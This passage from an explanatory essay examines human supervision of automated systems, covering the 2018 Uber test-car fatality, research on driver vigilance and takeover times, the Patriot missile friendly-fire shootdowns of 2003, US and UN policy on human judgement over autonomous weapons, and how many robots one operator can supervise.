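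Uber had also restricted the car's emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this wait began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

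The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by the British safety organisation Thatcham Research, a standard car also missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

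Vasquez was therefore the fallback in an emergency. A camera inside the car showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Streaming records showed that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Investigators who visited at night found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough, although the road looked very dark in the dashboard video.

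Uber had been weakening its supervision of the operators as it expanded the programme. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that Uber denied that cost was a factor. It also reports that operators found it harder to resist their phones when alone, and that five days before the crash a manager in Uber's truck division emailed executives urging them to bring back the second operator.

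Uber supervised its operators asynchronously, through video from cameras inside the cars. The video could have revealed phone use, but managers seldom reviewed it, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even these checks caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

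The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing, which drug use may have influenced, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed tests in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, removed the one-second hold and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

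### Who took the blame

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, avoiding a civil case that might have set a precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018). In March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but advised the police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

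In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. They also disputed what she had been looking at, saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

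*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discussed the crash before anyone was charged. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from cases such as Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. News reports focused on the pilots' errors. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under the official categories only the pilot could have failed.

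Elish expects moral crumple zones to form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, but does not claim that they form after every accident. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led operators to unknowingly give patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer took the blame. The operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had already identified the cause when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. The operator's position also matters. Unlike the Therac-25 operators, the Air France pilots had signs that something was wrong, but the system left them poorly placed to respond.

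The Tempe crash made headlines at once. Vasquez could have seen the danger, although the car gave her almost no warning. Within days, the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez. Engineers had delayed the braking and managers had removed the second operator, but only Vasquez was criminally charged.

It is harder to decide whether Vasquez had "limited control". She had no influence over the software, and its only alert came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. But she could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and she knew that Uber banned phones. Blaming her also didn't fully protect the technology, since Arizona suspended Uber's tests and Uber closed its Tempe operation. The case fits Elish's account of how blame falls on the nearest person better than it fits the idea that the operator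 could have done little. How much blame Vasquez deserves depends partly on whether companies can reasonably expect anyone to watch a car that nearly always drives well.

### Why watching is hard

The classic evidence comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing signals. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people sit alone for two hours and watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and participants had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and most of it appeared within the first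 hour.

The task was much duller than watching a road, but similar declines occur in driving simulators. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to monitor a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and report hazards. Participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on, and found the monitoring demanding and stressful. Unlike these participants, who had hazards to find, a driver in real traffic may go for hours without needing to intervene. Vasquez's car prompted her to take over only once in the 39 minutes before the crash.

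A second problem is automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it has worked well so far. It can develop over weeks. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so supervisors can become less attentive as a system becomes more reliable. In a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, volunteers drove cars with partial automation for about a month. By the end, drivers of one model, a Volvo, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The study was small, with only ten people driving the Volvo, but it recorded ordinary journeys.

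In 2013, Google lent self-driving prototypes to employees for their commutes. According to Wired, some of them typed on phones, curled their eyelashes or slept, despite instructions to watch the road. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to build cars that needed no human driver.

Neither problem fully explains what Vasquez did. The vigilance decrement affects people who are trying to watch, but she looked down repeatedly from early in the trip. Complacency fits better, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but she also chose to start a television show. Given the research, companies have good reason to expect both kinds of lapse and to design for them.

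### How long a takeover takes

Level 3 avoids the problem of constant watching but creates another, because the driver may know nothing about the traffic when the request comes. Suppose the car approaches roadworks while the driver is reading. The driver has to:

1. notice the alert;
2. look up at the road and mirrors;
3. understand what is happening, including what the cars behind are doing;
4. decide whether to brake, change lane or simply carry on;
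5. act, by moving hands and feet to the controls and using them.

The steps of taking over can overlap, and some drivers take the wheel before they understand the situation. Most studies measure takeover time up to the first deliberate steering or braking, so a short time does not prove that the driver was ready. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control.

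*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds, but ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

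Even that range understates the differences between people, because each figure is an average. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could be much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. If nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth takes 12, the mean is only 3 seconds, but the tenth driver is the one likely to crash. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports that the mean and the standard deviation rise together. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also make drivers less predictable.

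The time drivers take to resume control can vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people take over on a simulated motorway when nothing urgent was happening, and individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. Some of the slow drivers probably saw no reason to hurry, so the longest times don't measure the limits of human ability. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared five and seven seconds' warning. With the shorter warning, drivers reacted sooner but generally drove worse afterwards.

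At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers about 80 metres in the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. A ten-second warning has to come 300 metres ahead, and the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have needed more than 750 metres. A car can give that much warning of a motorway exit on its map, but usually not of debris or a stopped vehicle, which its sensors may detect much later.

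### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. When it came into force in 2021, it covered speeds up to 60 km/h on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

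When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must intensify the demand within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

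Ten seconds is far longer than the average takeover time in the pooled studies, but shorter than the slowest individual times. The rule still works for those slow drivers because the car keeps control while it waits and has a fallback if they never respond. At 30 metres per second, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for this manoeuvre, travels 300 metres while waiting and another 30² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 113 metres while braking. At 130 km/h the total is about 520 metres. The system must handle whatever happens over that distance, and the car may stop in a motorway lane, where another vehicle could hit it.

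Uber's test car worked in almost the opposite way. For one second, its software stopped trying to avoid the collision and relied on a person to act, and only then sounded an alert. Under Regulation 157, the car must first ask the person to take over and must keep driving while it waits for a response.

### Checking on the driver

If the fallback depends on a person, the car needs a way to tell whether that person is available. The cheapest method measures torque, the small twisting force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. It can't detect where the driver is looking, so a driver can satisfy it while reading a phone, and some owners have fooled it by hanging a weight on the wheel. It also misjudges people who hold the wheel lightly. When the IIHS recorded 14 people driving about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, the car issued 3,858 attention warnings. About half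 came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

A camera can follow the driver's eyes and head, which gives a closer measure of attention. But it cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it, and sunglasses or poor light can interfere. EU law has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who looks down for about 3.5 seconds. In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded roughly 2.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before impact for the car to stop in time, so Vasquez would have had only about half a second to react. Earlier warnings might have mattered more, since she had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes alone.

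Level 3 cars need a different check, because the driver is allowed to look away. Regulation 157 requires the car to confirm that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake. The car must detect at least two signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. A driver watching a film on the car's own screen would therefore pass.

In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation into how well Tesla's Autopilot kept drivers engaged. It had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough information, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping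 drivers engaged with controls that let them use it in unsuitable places, which created a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. These figures do not show whether Teslas crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because they don't include the distance driven in each mode.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent alerts and stricter checks by software update. Crashes continued after the update, so NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the changes were adequate. Other carmakers also had weak safeguards. In March 2024 the IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems from nine carmakers on how well they prevented misuse, and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

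### Level 2 and Level 3 in 2026

Level 2 systems have become more capable, but the driver's legal role has not changed. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" can make turns and stop at traffic lights on city streets, but the driver must watch the road at all times. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into the wrong lanes.

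Level 3 has spread slowly. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot in 2021 and later raised the system's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h. In January 2026 it left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class and promoted a Level 2 system for city driving instead. Demand had been low and the equipment was expensive. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, both for designated roads, with one limited to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h.

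Some lawmakers have begun to separate the driver's responsibility from the car's. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into effect in 2027, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself. The protection ends if the car asks the person to take over and they fail to do so within the time allowed. The length of that period will therefore affect who is to blame when a driver responds slowly.

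## Missile defence

An air-defence battery is a military unit that uses a radar, a control station and launchers to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Its crew may have as little time to act as a driver taking over from an automated car, but they cannot reduce the risk by slowing down. They can kill a friendly pilot if they fire at the wrong object, or let a missile through if they hold fire. The best-documented case is Patriot, which the US Army has used since 1984. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

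### Approving a shot or stopping one

Patriot's radar detects an object, and its computers track the object and classify it by its flight path and other characteristics. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF). According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. Crew members can add what they know from elsewhere, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and apply the rules of engagement, which set out when they may fire.

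In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two modes for the final decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Suppose twenty missiles arrive within a minute and the operator needs ten seconds to judge each one. In semi-automatic mode, the operator can approve six shots, so the battery never fires at the other fourteen. In automatic mode, the battery can fire at all twenty, but the operator can check only six of those decisions. If the operator fainted, the battery would keep firing only in automatic mode.

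Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer had little else to mistake for a target. Patriot fires into lower airspace, which friendly aircraft also use, and the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles involved steps too fast and complex for a person to direct. Hawley writes that the Army then became complacent because of its apparent success, and cut training and crew experience. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned against relying on the automatic mode, so he is not neutral, but the official inquiries support much of his account.

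### A Tornado that looked like a missile

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for it. The battery's crew checked IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

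The symbol was wrong for reasons the crew could not see. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF code as well, but the battery had not loaded it.

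The crew knew little about the airspace around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a nearby battery. The inquiry judged that with more information about the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without working IFF.

The crew had about one minute according to the British summary, but less than ten seconds according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The figures may measure different intervals, but neither source explains the difference.

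The firing mode is also uncertain. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode. It lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but the word there refers to the battery working without a direct link to headquarters. Hawley's account suggests automatic mode, since he blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on it.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

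### An F/A-18 and a second look

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to his ship.

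Two accounts describe how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary, in which one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the other units more confident that they were seeing a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

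In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, and nobody gave an order to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight, and the seeker detected the F/A-18 where the ballistic missile was expected to be.

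If Hawley is right, the standby arrangement again required a person to act before the system could fire, but at the wrong point. The officer's order released the launchers, and the software then applied that permission to whatever target it was already tracking. A prompt to approve firing at that specific track would have given the officer the intended decision.

The accounts also differ on blame. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missiles in flight. The spokeswoman and Hawley could both be right if commanders rejected the recommendation. Hawley thought a reprimand unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

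### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

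US Patriot units carried out only eleven engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. That rate is closer to what a crew needed to know when a missile symbol appeared than the rate per sortie, which was two shootdowns in 41,000, or about one in 20,000. The rate per sortie makes the system look extremely reliable, but it is a rough figure because many sorties never came near a battery.

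The crews had not learned to expect such errors. Hawley reports that earlier tests had revealed misclassifications, but that this information never reached operator training. The British inquiry found that training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills for tracking other air traffic. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions.

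The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and fixing the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed badly in many exercises. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. In a 2006 test of new software and command arrangements, Hawley's team still saw frequent simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

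### How much the human decision adds

Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. For years US rules had required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and he says officials considered the requirement met even by little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A person can improve on the machine's decisions only by sometimes disagreeing with it and being right. To do that, the person needs information the machine lacks or better judgement about the same information, and enough time to use either.

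The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had very little of this. They made a separate check, the IFF query, but the computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a missile, so the check added less than it seemed to. Their decision could still have made a difference, because the British inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had delayed firing. A crew with working communications and practice at spotting false alarms could have made use of a minute, but this is much less likely with under ten seconds. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar.

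Experience and rank alone do not solve the problem. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the incident entirely avoidable. The ship's captain had low situation awareness, and his team could not help him regain it.

People less worried by automatic modes reply that humans exercise judgement long before the shot, when they choose the mode, the zone to defend, the rules of engagement and when to switch the system on. The US delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons made a similar point, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020). The delegation said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgement, whereas automation can be a way of carrying judgement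 out.

In 2003 the earlier choices did matter more than the last one. People had set broad classification criteria, sent a battery into action without its communications equipment, and planned the Tornado's route home without allowing for Patriot's field of fire. A better choice at any of these points might have saved the aircraft. But the people who made those choices could not know that this Tornado would return with failed IFF equipment, and only someone present that night could have allowed for it. The F/A-18 case shows another weakness in the reply, because on Hawley's account the officer chose the moment of activation without realising it.

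Rules on firing can also be too strict. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission. Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily no more missiles came. He accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who tried to check every shot would be overwhelmed.

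### Directive 3000.09

US policy relies heavily on those earlier choices. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, revised a policy first issued in 2012. It requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It does not define that phrase or require a person to approve each shot.

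The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. By these definitions Patriot is semi-autonomous in one mode and an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon in the other. Several requirements give the idea of human judgement some content:

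- The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take itself.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from an operator.
- Testing must be realistic and must include an enemy who adapts.
- The armed services must certify that operators have had the training to exercise judgement, and must review that training periodically.

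The first requirement is directly relevant to the officer who did not realise that "ready" meant "fire", and the last to crews who had learned to trust the software. Such rules may not change practice, however. Hawley found that the older demand for positive human control had little effect on how the Army developed or ran its air defences.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need. This review does not apply to operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles, not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this exception when it protects a base from missiles. The exception covers only the senior review, so the requirement for human judgement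 still applies.

Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised the revision for leaving the central phrase as ambiguous as it was in 2012. The ambiguity has a practical use, since requiring a person to approve every shot would forbid the automatic mode needed against twenty simultaneous missiles, but it also makes it hard to tell when someone has broken the rule.

The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it, and ordered a review every year after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists respect for the chain of command among the memorandum's aims for autonomous weapons. Senator Gallego's office published a letter with questions about the new version, including how it would prevent friendly fire against US troops.

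### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaign groups, including Human Rights Watch, prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" and want a treaty that requires such control. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters usually mean that a person must understand the weapon and the situation well enough to foresee what the weapon will do, and must have the time and means to intervene. Many would also limit the kinds of target a weapon may attack, and where and for how long it may operate.

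The United States has resisted the word "control". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that US officials consider it misleading and too restrictive, because it suggests a weapon that depends on constant human input. In practice the two positions overlap, since limits on area and time are also choices that people make beforehand. They differ in a case like the Tornado. Under the US wording, a commander's sound decision to use automatic mode could count as the necessary judgement, even if the crew had no real chance to correct a mistake. Under a requirement for meaningful control, the crew's lack of information and time would itself be a failing. The US delegation uses the example of an operator who presses the button by reflex to argue that control is the wrong test, while campaigners use it to argue that control must be meaningful.

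The main UN talks take place in Geneva among the members of a treaty on conventional weapons, who decide by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. By 2025 the negotiators' draft had combined the rival terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The negotiators had until a review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 to keep working towards one. The United States and Russia voted against.

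The United States and China have also discussed this directly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Two years later, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included it.

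Bessent said that humans should always be "involved" in military decisions that AI makes and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). Being "involved" could mean anything from approving each shot to switching on automatic mode, and people were involved in that looser sense in both Patriot shootdowns. It is also unclear whether one battery's decision to fire counts as a "major" action. By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

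## One operator supervising many robots

A person supervising several robots, like a Patriot operator facing many missiles, can deal with only so many in a given time. But a robot in trouble can often stop and wait, and one that is working well needs no attention. The number of robots one person can run, called fan-out, therefore depends on how often each robot needs the person and for how long.

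### Neglect time and interaction time

The computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich proposed estimating fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works well unattended, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it alone again.

Suppose a warehouse robot works for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help. Once the operator has helped it, they have 60 seconds before it needs them again, which is enough to help six other robots for 10 seconds each. Including the first robot, the operator can run seven. In general:

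fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7 robots. The operator has no time to spare, because seven robots at 10 seconds each fill the 70-second cycle. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise fan-out to 13, so better help screens can increase it as much as better robots can.

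Musić and Hirche, in *Control sharing in human-robot team interaction*, give the formula as a maximum for identical robots that work independently. The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that the operator can switch between them instantly.

### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and colleagues, who studied people controlling several drones, added the time a robot spends waiting for attention:

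fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each warehouse robot waits 10 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 7 to 60/(10 + 10) + 1 = 4.

A robot may wait because the operator is helping another one or hasn't noticed that it has stopped. The operator also needs time to understand each robot's situation, such as what it was carrying and whether anyone is standing nearby. If understanding the situation takes 5 seconds and nothing else causes a delay, fan-out is 5. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites work suggesting that switching between tasks can make people perform worse, especially when the tasks are similar. An operator with twenty identical robots may therefore find it hard to remember which robot has which problem.

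Queues form even when the operator has time to spare. The figures below come from a standard queueing calculation. Work still averages 60 seconds and help 10 seconds, but both times vary at random, following exponential distributions.

| Robots | Average wait before help begins | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 seconds | 3.2 |
| 7 | 16 seconds | 4.9 |
| 10 | 35 seconds | 5.7 |

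With perfect timing, six of seven robots would be working while the operator helped the seventh. When robots need help at random times, fewer than five are working on average, although the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time. Adding three robots more than doubles the wait for help and puts less than one extra robot to work. How much waiting is acceptable depends on what a robot can do in the meantime. A warehouse robot can park, but a drone with a low battery cannot wait long. The remote staff of driverless taxis also have to manage such queues.

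The formula also fails when the robots' tasks depend on each other. If two robots carry a table together, a fault in either one stops both. If each needs help at random times, about once a minute on average, the pair needs help about every 30 seconds, and the operator may have to understand both robots' positions before moving either. Robots can also get in each other's way, so neglect time falls as the fleet grows. But one instruction may restart a whole group, and then it makes little sense to count interaction time separately for each robot.

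The operator's recent workload may matter too. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. After a small drop in the number of drones, they tended to find a clip at least as demanding as when the number had stayed the same. After a small rise, they tended to find it no more demanding. When the number changed by eight or more, this pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

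The effects of the small changes were modest, and software could do most of this kind of monitoring. But the results suggest that an operator who can manage twelve robots may do worse just after the fleet suddenly grows from four to twelve. Hunt and colleagues think it is impractical to define one swarm size for every task and interface.

### Giving a group a goal or a play

An operator who commands each robot separately has more work as robots are added. The operator can instead give the whole group a goal and let software divide the work among the robots. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* describes research in which such methods kept operators' workload about the same across different swarm sizes.

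In one method, the operator uses a tablet to mark the areas that matter. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), each robot then keeps choosing movements that bring the time the swarm has spent in each area closer to what the operator wants. For example, if the operator wants 70% of the search time spent around a school and 30% around a car park, but the robots have so far split their time equally, they will shift towards the school without anyone choosing which robots should go. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a related system that converts touchscreen gestures into a similar map of search priorities and sends it to every robot, so the operator gives the same command however many robots there are.

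Another method uses "plays", a term from team sports for manoeuvres a team prepares in advance. An operator might choose an inspection play and point to a building. Software then selects nearby drones with suitable cameras, and the drones work out their own routes. The operator can adjust the play or stop it.

In both methods, the operator sees less of what individual robots are doing. A map of the search may show that one side of a building is getting little coverage, but not that two robots are stuck behind a fence there. Hunt and colleagues note that summary displays such as heat maps can reduce workload, but operators often still need to look at single robots to diagnose faults. Musić and Hirche warn that situation awareness declines as a robot team does more for itself. As in Bainbridge's process plants, this matters most when the automation fails, but with many robots the operator must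 also find out which one has failed.

### The OFFSET field exercises

The largest published field test of this approach came from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It held six exercises in mock towns that the Army uses for urban training. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who belonged to one of the two competing teams, report on the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

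The team's swarm of small drones and wheeled robots had to search the town for a "high-value target" and secure it. DARPA had put up printed markers, similar to QR codes, to represent clues, civilians, enemy fighters and explosives. Some markers had radio beacons that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop its mission until a medic revived it.

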